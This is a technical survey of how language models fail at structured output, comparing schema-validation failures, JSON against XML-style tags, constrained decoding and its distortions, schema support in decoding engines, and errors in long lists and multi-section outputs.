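
GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates (13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0%), but mostly for different reasons, so a fix for one model would do little for the others.

Most of Sonnet 4.6's failures were text slightly over the length limits. Eight were coverage notes of 251 to 315 characters, where the limit was 250, and most of the other length failures were answers of 417 to 500 characters, where the limit was 400. When Verma checked the same 178 replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 length failures passed, and total failures fell from 28 to 10. Raising the limits is the obvious fix if they are arbitrary, but the pipeline needs shorter text if, for example, a database column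 holds only 250 characters.

GPT-4o's main problem was returning the schema, which higher limits can't prevent. It did this in 29 of its 70 first attempts at the final step and never in the other two steps. A filled-in example in the prompt might help, though Verma didn't test this.

For GPT-4o mini, the main problem was identifiers, which had to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. Identifiers can fail for different reasons. One GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` for a street address, which starts with a digit. When Verma changed the rule to allow this, two GPT-5.6 models no longer produced that error, but they still produced identifiers longer than 31 characters. Pydantic reported both faults as pattern mismatches because the length limit was part of the same pattern. A separate rule for length would distinguish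 them.

The same model can fail for different reasons on different types of question. Sonnet 5 failed 21.6% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 21.1% on financial ones. Code fences caused 81% of the general-knowledge failures but only 25% of the financial ones, where length was the most common problem.

Verma wrote the classifier and was the only person to label failures by hand. In a blind check of 100 failures, Verma's labels matched the classifier's 69 times. Most mismatches were length violations that are hard to see without counting characters, and none came from the classifier misapplying its rules. However, nobody independent has tested whether the categories are the right ones. The questions were the first ones in two public datasets instead of a random sample, and one person wrote all the schemas. The experiment with Sonnet 4.6 shows that different limits would have produced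 a different mix of failures. The failure rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model, but the finding about hidden errors depends much less on these design choices.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

Verma tested only whether replies matched the schema, so a reply that dates the new buoy to 2021 would pass. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) also measured how often the values were right. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared every value in the reply with a reference answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings. The models received all of them as text, so the results don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

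On the encyclopedia passages, the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time. The best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. The best scores for correct values were lower on the other sources, at 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97% of its replies on the encyclopedia passages, but fewer than half of its replies had every value right. In one meeting, the participants described a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". Checking the reply against a schema would not reveal this error, because both answers are plausible strings in the right field.

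The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate how often the models were wrong. A value counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so "United States" gets no credit where the reference has "American". Lists must also follow the reference's order, so a correct list of ferry facts, which have no natural order, could score close to zero.

The 17 to 31% of values that Singh and colleagues describe as wrong "despite valid structure" include values from replies that failed the schema check, because those replies get zero for all their values. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-OSS 20B, got 69.3% overall, but only 85.8% of its replies passed the check. Dividing 69.3 by 85.8 gives about 81% for the replies that passed, compared with about 85% for GLM-4.7. Much of the gap between the best and worst models therefore comes from broken formats, but even the best model has many mismatched values in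 valid JSON.

### JSON or XML-style tags

Several studies from 2026 compare tags with JSON, and most slightly favour JSON. In *Structure-BiEval*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models plain-language descriptions of nested data and asked them to write the data as JSON or XML. All but one did better with JSON. MiniMax-M1 scored 21.7% lower with XML, and DeepSeek-V3.2 10.3% lower. XML can store a value in its own tag or as an attribute of another tag, and the descriptions didn't specify which to use, so some of the gap may come from correct data written in the form that wasn't expected.

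Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested six open models with at most 32 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for JSON, 65% of replies were valid, compared with 61% for XML, 51% for LaTeX and 47% for Markdown. The paper describes these rates as high, but three of the models gave valid replies only 36 to 40% of the time. Its XML grammar forbids angle brackets in the text, so a solution containing "x < 3" would have failed if they used that grammar to judge validity.

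With very simple requests, the difference almost disappears. Parikh asked 44 models for a single word in various formats. At least 90% of the time, 43 models kept to the format for JSON, 41 for XML, 39 for CSV and 37 for YAML. A flat list of facts is closer to this test than to Zhao and colleagues' nested data.

Some engineers prefer XML to JSON. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents. The system uses XML because models often produce JSON with missing commas, unescaped quotes or invented field names. But it also checks every reply against a schema, which works equally well with JSON, and the paper doesn't compare the two formats.

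The names used in a format may affect accuracy more than its brackets do. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested two small models on turning food orders into structured data. Writing "extra cheese" instead of "+cheese" in an otherwise identical notation raised accuracy by 7.8 and 5.4 percentage points when the models had the most training data. Accuracy differed much less between JSON and another notation full of brackets. This is a reason to give tags and fields ordinary names, such as "fact" instead of "f1".

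The most likely reason that models keep to different formats is that developers train them on different ones. Much of this training concerns tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks other software to do something. Three technical reports from late 2026 show the range:

- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trains the model to write its calls as a JSON array.
- *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses XML-style tags with plain text inside them, and JSON only for lists and objects, so ordinary text needs no backslashes.
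- *K2-Horizon* (2026) mixes JSON and two kinds of XML, with half of the calls in plain XML.

These excerpts of training practice don't show how well the habit carries over to formats users request, but Parikh found indirect evidence that JSON and XML affect models differently from other formats. Asking for either made different models' answers more alike, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in ordinary chat but always did when asked for JSON. A pipeline that asks a model to brainstorm document types in JSON may therefore get less variety than one that asks for plain text.

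Models also differ in whether they add code fences, even between versions. Verma found no fences in 502 replies from Sonnet 4.6, but they were the main cause of failure in the newer Sonnet 5. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) gave several open models the same request. The DeepSeek and Phi models always added a fence, Mistral never did, and gpt-oss 20B occasionally did. A parser that works with one model may therefore reject every reply from its replacement.

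## Enforcing a format during decoding

Constrained decoding can prevent most of these format failures. At each step, software removes every possible next token that would break the required format. This guarantees that a finished reply has correct tags and brackets, but it can also change what the model writes between them.

### Masking one token at a time

Before generation starts, the software compiles the format into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as text arrives. For the ferry list, the format could be this regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns):

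```
(<fact>[^<\n]{1,150}</fact>\n){20}
```

The pattern requires an opening tag, 1 to 150 characters that are neither "<" nor a line break, a closing tag and a line break, repeated twenty times. The automaton's current state records how much of the pattern is complete, for example that the output is 37 characters into the text of item four. JSON allows objects inside objects, so enforcing it generally requires a parser that also tracks open brackets. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses a parser that takes the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next.

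Generation is then a loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out roughly as follows:

1. The software moves the automaton forward by the last token written.
2. It lists every token that could still lead to a valid output. This list is the mask.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities.
4. The software sets the probability of every token outside the mask to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
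5. It picks a token, appends it and starts again. The mask includes the end marker only when the output is complete.

In the notation used earlier for a model's probabilities, with V<sub>t</sub> for the set of tokens in the mask at step t, the fourth step is

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{Z_t} \ \text{ if } y_t \in V_t, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_t} \pi(v \mid q, y_{<t})$$

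In the sample reply, the item about Merrin has no closing tag. Here are invented probabilities for what follows "The lifeboat crew came from Merrin.", where the tag should have been. For simplicity, each candidate is a single token.

| Next token | Model's probability | In the mask? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `</fact>` | 0.50 | yes | 0.77 |
| line break | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| "They" | 0.15 | yes | 0.23 |
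| end marker | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 0.65, so the software divides each one by 0.65. The model can no longer leave the tag unclosed. But "They", which would start a second fact in the same item, has also become more likely.

Enforcing a format doesn't have to slow generation. On simple schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 15.4 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained model, 30.3 with the engine Outlines and 6.4 with Guidance, which skips ahead where the format dictates the next text. Compiling the schema can also take time. In a 2026 test of small models, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema, while Outlines averaged 2 to 5 seconds.

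### Why masking distorts the distribution

Rejection sampling instead lets the model write freely and discards every invalid reply. The remaining replies follow the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. The method is very slow when valid replies are rare. Masking is much faster but generally gives a different distribution, as Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*.

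*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a format that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model in the example picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. Without a mask, each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32, so each valid string should have a probability of 1/17 after the invalid ones are discarded. With a mask, the first digit is still 0 half the time, because a 0 can lead to a valid string. Every later digit then has to be 0, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

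The effect can make an answer wrong. When Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time without constraints, but only 30% of the time with this format enforced. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a field that takes only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model might write "890000" instead.

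An exact count has the same problem. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model starts the ferry list with whole events 70% of the time and with separate details 30% of the time. Without masking, 10% of the lists that start with whole events reach exactly twenty items, compared with 60% of those that start with separate details. Lists that start with separate details therefore make up 72% of those that reach twenty without masking. Masking leaves the first choice at 70 to 30, since both openings can still lead to twenty items. It changes the output only when the model would otherwise stop too early or go on too long, and by then the model may have run out of material.

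To get the restricted distribution exactly, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a valid output:

$$Q(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_{\le t})$$

Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. In the binary example, c is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. Masking in effect treats c as 1 for every allowed token. This does little harm when the model would nearly always follow the format without masking, because c is then close to 1 for every token it is likely to write. Computing c exactly is impractical because it requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations.

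Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c from earlier attempts. The first attempt uses ordinary masking. The algorithm records how much probability the mask removed at each step, then works backwards from the end to lower its estimates of c for every prefix of that attempt. After one attempt that produces 00000, the estimates reflect how unlikely a valid string is after a first 0, so later attempts mostly start with 1. With enough attempts, the estimates converge on the true values. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can correct for an error only after encountering it, so it slows down badly when a model can make many different errors.

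Özgü and colleagues do this work before generation. They collect 1,000 unconstrained replies per format and train a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the candidate token, whether the reply will be valid. On grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on, rewarding it for good complete outputs. None of these tests involved long lists of facts.

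### Does enforcing a format harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues gave five models reasoning tasks, such as maths word problems and joining the last letters of four names, under increasingly strict format requirements. Scores generally fell as the formats became stricter, although JSON mode often helped with classification. One of the large drops occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo, in JSON mode, put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply to the last-letter task, so it answered before doing any reasoning. With an enforced schema, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on the maths problems, compared with 94.6% in free text, but it did better with the schema on the last-letter task (86.1% against 83.1%).

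Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has a stake in the answer. He mainly objected that the prompts differed. A JSON-mode prompt given to Llama 3 8B for the last-letter task included the instruction that it "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, describe the fields or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran three tasks, and structured output scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on each. Geng and colleagues used his prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and four engines, and also found equal or better scores with constraints. The highest-scoring engine was Guidance, whose project hosts their benchmark.

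Newer studies disagree about the cause. Lee and colleagues tested ten models and found that most of the loss comes from asking for a format in the prompt, that masking adds little, and that recent closed models mostly avoid the loss. Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

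Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the format must allow the correct answer Y\*. The mask then divides the probability of each token in Y\* by a number no greater than 1, so that

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ \ge\ P(Y^*)$$

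This is compatible with the distortion. In the binary example, each string that starts with 1 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, but rejection sampling would raise it to 1/17. Masking therefore never makes a valid correct answer less likely than it is in a single unconstrained attempt, but it can make that answer less likely than it is in a pipeline that retries until the format is right. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning written inside the constrained JSON, where the mask may change the reasoning.

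In experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free writing when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from also restricting the answer's content, for example to exactly four letters. Forcing a style of reasoning was less reliable. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

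### Two studies of small models

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found much larger losses in models with at most 3 billion parameters. In the main test, three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 short problems in several formats. Enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

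The loss was smaller for a pipeline, because many of the correct answers in the unenforced replies were in objects that a program couldn't use. The share of replies that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The rise in valid but wrong replies, from 49.5% to 88.9%, is more worrying, because a parser catches only broken replies. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the schema.

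Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B fill in 200 calendar requests. The share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when a schema was enforced, although every reply was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes. Masking alone can't easily explain the drop. If the unconstrained replies always satisfied the schema, a mask that matched it exactly would have had almost nothing to remove. The engine may have enforced a spacing or field order that the schema leaves open, or the validity check may have overlooked a code fence that the engine would have blocked. Ray's results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

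*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that constraints mostly helped. The study tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, four of the models broke the schema on one to three tasks each. With either Outlines or XGrammar, no model broke the schema on any task. Content scores also rose, from 0.78 to 0.99 for Llama 3.2 3B. Some models had written prices as text, like "$4.98", and the constraints forced them to write numbers instead.

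The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Ray's main schema had no field for working out an answer, while most of Chavan's tasks involved copying information or filling in simple fields. In a smaller test, Ray's models did best when they solved the problem first and then put the answer into the schema. They got 40.7% right this way and 26.8% with the answer-only schema, and nearly all replies were valid either way.

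Software can allow free reasoning and enforce a format in the same reply. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a method that lets the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, and only then turns on the mask. Red Hat (2025) describes a similar feature in vLLM, a program for running models, that enforces a schema on just part of the output. Writing facts from a supplied description is closer to Chavan's tasks than to Ray's, so applying a format after any reasoning should reduce the ferry list's accuracy only slightly.

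### Uneven support for schemas

All of this assumes that the engine enforces the schema it receives. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 real JSON schemas. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output was valid. The table shows coverage for function calls and for two sets of schemas from GitHub, an easy set with 10 to 30 fields per schema and a hard set with 100 to 500.

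| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

The first five rows use the same 1-billion-parameter model, so they are comparable with each other but not with the last two. OpenAI and Gemini scored low mainly because they rejected most schemas. When OpenAI accepted one, the output was valid at least 92% of the time in every set. Outlines often timed out, and on the GitHub schemas it did worse than using no constraints. The results are from January 2025, and the engines have probably improved since.

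Engines can also get a schema wrong without reporting an error. They may block valid outputs (over-constrained) or allow invalid ones (under-constrained). On a separate test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories and Guidance in one. The ferry list needs "minItems" and "maxItems", which set the length of a list. Outlines supported both but often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process schemas with features like these, perhaps because an automaton that counts to twenty needs a separate copy of its states for each item. An engine that accepted "minItems: 20" without enforcing it would let short lists through without warning, so a pipeline should still count the items.

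### Large schemas and hosted models

Masking requires access to the model's probabilities, so users of closed models depend on providers' structured-output modes. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested these modes on 35 PDF documents and five schemas, using six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When the schema was given only in the prompt, 51% of replies were valid, compared with 37% when the structured-output modes were used.

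The structured-output modes produced 30 fewer valid replies in total than putting the schema in the prompt, mostly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema, which has 31 fields. With that schema as text in the prompt, 26 of 42 replies had been valid. The other four schemas account for the remaining four lost replies.

The largest schema covers company financial reports and has 369 fields. No model returned a valid reply for it in either condition. With the schema in the prompt, 20 of the 42 attempts failed because of a trailing comma, which a strict JSON parser rejects. A mask would prevent that error, but the structured-output modes couldn't handle a schema of this size.

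On research papers, which have long lists of citations, the modes had opposite effects on different models. The share of fields that GPT-5.2 got right rose from 6% to 51%, while both Claude models fell to zero. On loan agreements, GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may reduce the model's attention to the document. But invalid replies count as zero in these scores, and there were only ten loan agreements, so two invalid replies would be enough to lower GPT-5's score by about that much.

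They also point out that a mask forces the model to write every required field before it can stop. With the schema only in the prompt, a model that is running out of tokens can skip fields and close the object early. If a masked model reaches the token limit first, the JSON is incomplete, because the format guarantee covers only replies that finish.

### What a mask can enforce in the ferry list

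The regular expression at the start of this section would prevent two of the four errors in the sample reply:

| Error in the sample reply | With the mask |
|---|---|
| 19 items in place of 20 | impossible in a finished reply |
| Merrin item left unclosed | impossible |
| Two facts in the Tolland item | still possible |
| New buoy dated 2021 in place of 2020 | still possible |

In the earlier formula for list length, s<sub>i</sub> was the probability of stopping after item i. The mask sets it to 0 for the first nineteen items and to 1 for the twentieth, so the list has exactly twenty items no matter how badly the model counts.

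Atomicity and agreement with the description depend on meaning, which the automaton doesn't represent. A length limit is a poor substitute. The Tolland item has 59 characters and two facts, while "The buoy had drifted 300 metres from its charted position." has 58 characters and only one. A limit of 50 characters would also cut facts off instead of making the model write shorter ones, leaving, for example, "Ines Tolland led the inquiry, which blamed a drift".

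Dates seem easier to control, since a program could build a new pattern for each description that allows only the years it mentions. Suppose a description mentions 2019 and 2020, the right year is 2020, and the model gives 2021 a probability of 60%, 2020 30% and 2019 10%. Blocking 2021 raises the probability of 2020 to 75%, but it also raises the probability of 2019 to 25%. Checking only that the year appears in the description would miss that error.

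Enforcing an exact count causes the most trouble when the description has too few facts. Suppose the model has written its fifteenth and last real fact and gives the end marker a probability of 98%. The mask blocks the end marker and leaves only another opening tag, which now has a probability of 100%. The model then has to fill the new item, and because the mask doesn't favour true statements over false ones, it may split, repeat or invent a fact.

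Such text can be meaningless, as one of Chavan's tasks shows. The models had to call two functions, one to search the web and one to send an email, but the schema required only one call. Qwen3-0.6B left out the email with or without a mask. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Requiring two calls would have forced Qwen to add a second one, but not to write a sensible email. The padding experiments described earlier produced similar filler when the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" was returned as a request.

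A schema can let the model return fewer facts by allowing any number of items up to twenty, or by accepting an explicit null in place of a fact. The pipeline can then detect and handle a short list, instead of receiving a full one that contains filler. This works only if the model uses the option, and in those padding experiments even the words "up to k" in the prompt made lists longer.

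## What breaks as the output gets longer

Twenty facts about the ferry make a short output of about 500 tokens. Pipelines also need much longer lists, such as the 75 document types that Donnelly and colleagues generated for each key fact.

Suppose the researcher has a longer description of 3,000 tokens and asks for 200 facts of about 25 tokens each. When the model starts the fifth item, its own output makes up 3% of its context, and the instruction at the end of the prompt is 100 tokens back. By the start of the 200th item, the output has grown to 62% of the context and the instruction is about 5,000 tokens back. The context also includes 199 earlier items that the model can imitate, including any faulty ones.

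Each item is also another chance to stop. If the model ends the list too early with a probability of 0.5% after each item, 91% of twenty-item lists reach the last item, but only 37% of 200-item lists do. Long lists can therefore fail more often even if the model never gets worse at writing items. (They also have more constraints to meet, which lowers the all-pass rate separately.)

### Earlier measurements

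Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. If d is the difference between the actual and the target length, divided by the target, the score for an exact length is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

A text 10% too long scores 82, one 10% too short scores 61, and one half the required length scores 8. The best model, o3-mini, averaged 75. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37 as targets rose from 256 to 2,048 words, and no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models refused, stopped early or took a similar shortcut in more than 10% of responses on average. But the scores also depend on how well a model counts words, so they don't apply directly to lists.

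*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with a single correct output, such as copying data from a web page into a table or listing every city on a route. The table compares the shortest and longest versions of these tasks. In the longest versions, outputs averaged 3,700 tokens for the data-copying task and 5,800 for the route task, compared with about 500 in the shortest.

| Model | Table rows, short | Table rows, long | Whole route correct, short | Whole route correct, long |
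|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3 | 70.0 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 65.5 | 98% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0 | 51.7 | 70% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 74.8 | 46.4 | 95% | 31% |

A route counts as correct only if every step is right, so scores would fall with length even if the error rate per step stayed constant. At that constant rate, GPT-4o's score would fall from 98% on short routes to about 79% on long ones, but it actually fell to 34%. Gemini's would fall from 97% to 70%, but it actually scored 81%. GPT-4o therefore made more errors per step on the long routes, while Gemini's results show no such increase.

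The table task is closer to a list of facts. Its score gives credit for each correct row, so it would not change with output length if the error rate per row stayed constant. The score fell for all four models, but the web pages also grew from 12,000 to 38,000 tokens on average, so longer output may not be the only cause.

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested outputs such as a year of diary entries, with instructions that applied to a range of entries or recurred at intervals. This can catch a model that writes enough entries but leaves out what entry 200 should contain. The similarly named *LongGenBench* (2024) puts many separate questions into one prompt. Newer models also had trouble with long outputs in *LongWeave* (2025), which tested 23 models on outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. Even the best did worse as the outputs grew.

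### Length and copied errors

A late item may be wrong because the output is long or because the model is copying its earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues divided the correct output into four parts and gave the models all the parts before the one they had to write. Accuracy was still lower in the later parts, even though the models had no mistakes of their own to copy, so length alone does some harm.

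*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave models invented histories of their own earlier answers and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the next answers were. Larger models were no less affected, but the share of errors did not affect the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 when reasoning was turned on.

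Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that a single example with a corrupted rule substantially lowered performance on tasks where models had to infer a rule from examples. The ferry list prompt states the rules, however, so a model doesn't have to infer them from the items it has already written.

### When a pattern overrides an instruction

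Models sometimes continue a pattern even when the prompt tells them not to. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gave models an alternating sequence, such as A, B, A, B, A, and told them to break the pattern. All the models did poorly, and several larger ones did worse than the smallest model in their family.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how much repetition it takes to make a model break an instruction. In their simplest test, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". They then insert between 1 and 50 question-and-answer turns in which the assistant answers "EU", and record how the model answers the next question. Other tests require full responses, such as translating each question into Russian when the inserted turns are in French.

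The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all the turn counts tested. It also gives the turn count at which the rate first fell to 50% or below.

| Model | Fixed reply: followed | 50% or below at | Full response: followed | 50% or below at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 turns |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 turns | 67% | 22 |
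| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |

More turns also push the instruction further back, so the experiment combines the effects of repetition and distance. But distance can't explain the fastest failures, because one short question and the answer "EU" add only a few tokens.

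Opus 4.6 also followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or fitted the model's trained values, such as "I love being helpful", but only 6% of the time when the sentence was the opposite.

Reasoning helped a lot, raising GPT-5.2's rate for fixed replies from 10% or 17% (Camassa and Shiller's tables differ) to 64%, and its rate for full responses to 92%. But in one example, Hermes-4 70B concluded in its reasoning that every answer should be "USA" and then answered "EU".

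Unlike the fixed replies, the full responses vary from turn to turn and require the model to pay attention to the question. Two follow-up tests on three models suggest that variety is what helps. Models were still easily swayed when they had to classify each question with a single word, which requires reading it. They resisted much better when they ignored the question and wrote a few sentences on a set topic.

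In a list of tagged facts, the facts vary but the tags are the same every time. If the first items have correct tags, the repetition should help the model keep to the format. If the model drops the closing tag from several items in a row, that error may spread more easily than a habit of putting two facts in an item. This is a guess, because Camassa and Shiller tested separate turns that all broke the instruction, which is a much stronger signal than one or two faulty items in a long list.

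### Up to 500 sections

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, tested much longer outputs with a benchmark called VOLTBench. Its tasks require 5 to 500 sections, which may be chapters of a story, days of a diary, floors of a building, Python functions or company profiles in JSON. The longest tasks require about 100,000 words.

The researchers sent each request five times to see how much the length varied. For N outputs with lengths L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>N</sub>, a mean length of μ and a target of L\*, the main measures are

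$$\text{LSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i-\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{LVC} = \frac{\text{LSD}}{\mu}, \qquad \text{MLA} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|\mu-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

LSD is the standard deviation of the length in words. LVC is LSD divided by the mean length, so that short and long outputs can be compared. MLA measures how close the mean length is to the target. The table shows results for a 100-chapter story with a target of 20,000 words.

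| Model | Mean words | LVC | MLA | Mean chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 9.3% | 20.7 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% | 6.5% | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 2.2% | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

(Five runs can't average 4.33 chapters, DeepSeek-R1's unrounded figure, so some rows must be based on a different number of runs, probably three.)

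In most failures, the model either stopped early, sometimes with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful," or skipped sections. One output contains chapters 1 to 10, then chapter 40, the last one requested, followed by the end-of-document marker. A program that checked only the last chapter number and the end marker would accept it. Less often, a model repeated phrases such as "greatly esteemed" until the end of the output.

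According to He and colleagues, every model failed when asked for more than 50 sections. Their results for Python functions seem to contradict this. GPT-4o mini got an average of 84.6% of 100 requested functions right, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points. Over five runs, only four perfect outputs and one with 23 correct functions would produce those figures. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 99.8%. If the scores are correct functions divided by functions requested, as the paper defines them, both models usually wrote all 100. The claim may apply only to prose. A list of facts is probably closer to the functions, since its items are short and largely independent.

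In another test, some of the sections had their own constraints: a given first letter, a required keyword or a set theme. The longest outputs were supposed to have 500 sections, 100 of them constrained, and no model delivered more than 40 of those correctly. Sections that a model never wrote also count as failures, so the models didn't necessarily forget the other constraints. A model that made no mistakes but stopped after section 200 would meet about 40 of them. The number of constrained sections also grew with the requested length, from 1 to 100, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

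The models tested in VOLTBench are mostly small or date from 2024 and early 2025. Current frontier models would probably do much better, but there seem to be no published results for them on lists of several hundred items.

### Stable length, consistent failure

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest LVC in the table and wrote exactly two chapters every time, so it is the most stable model by those measures. But only one other model, a much smaller one, was further from the requested 100 chapters.

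He et al. call this "pseudo-stability" and give another example from an older benchmark. When they asked a model for 2,000 words, it wrote 870 on average (standard deviation 158). When they asked for 16,000, it wrote 913 (standard deviation 174). The length hardly varied because the model stopped at about the same point whatever the target was.

The mean can also mislead. If half the outputs were empty and half were twice the requested length, MLA would be a perfect 100. Anyone who needs exactly 200 facts should therefore count the outputs that have exactly 200.

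### Attention before a failure

To look for a cause, the VOLTBench team tracked how strongly a model attends to the part of the prompt that states the constraints. If C is the set of tokens in that part, and A<sub>j</sub><sup>(l,h,t)</sup> is the weight that attention head h in layer l gives to token j at step t, their measure is roughly

$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|C|\,L\,H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in C} A_j^{(l,h,t)}$$

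where L and H are the numbers of layers and heads. During normal writing, this average peaked at the start of each section, as if the model were checking what to write next. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks continued for about 1,500 tokens and then vanished, and the model began repeating itself. In a run of Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually large peak came just before the model jumped to the final section.

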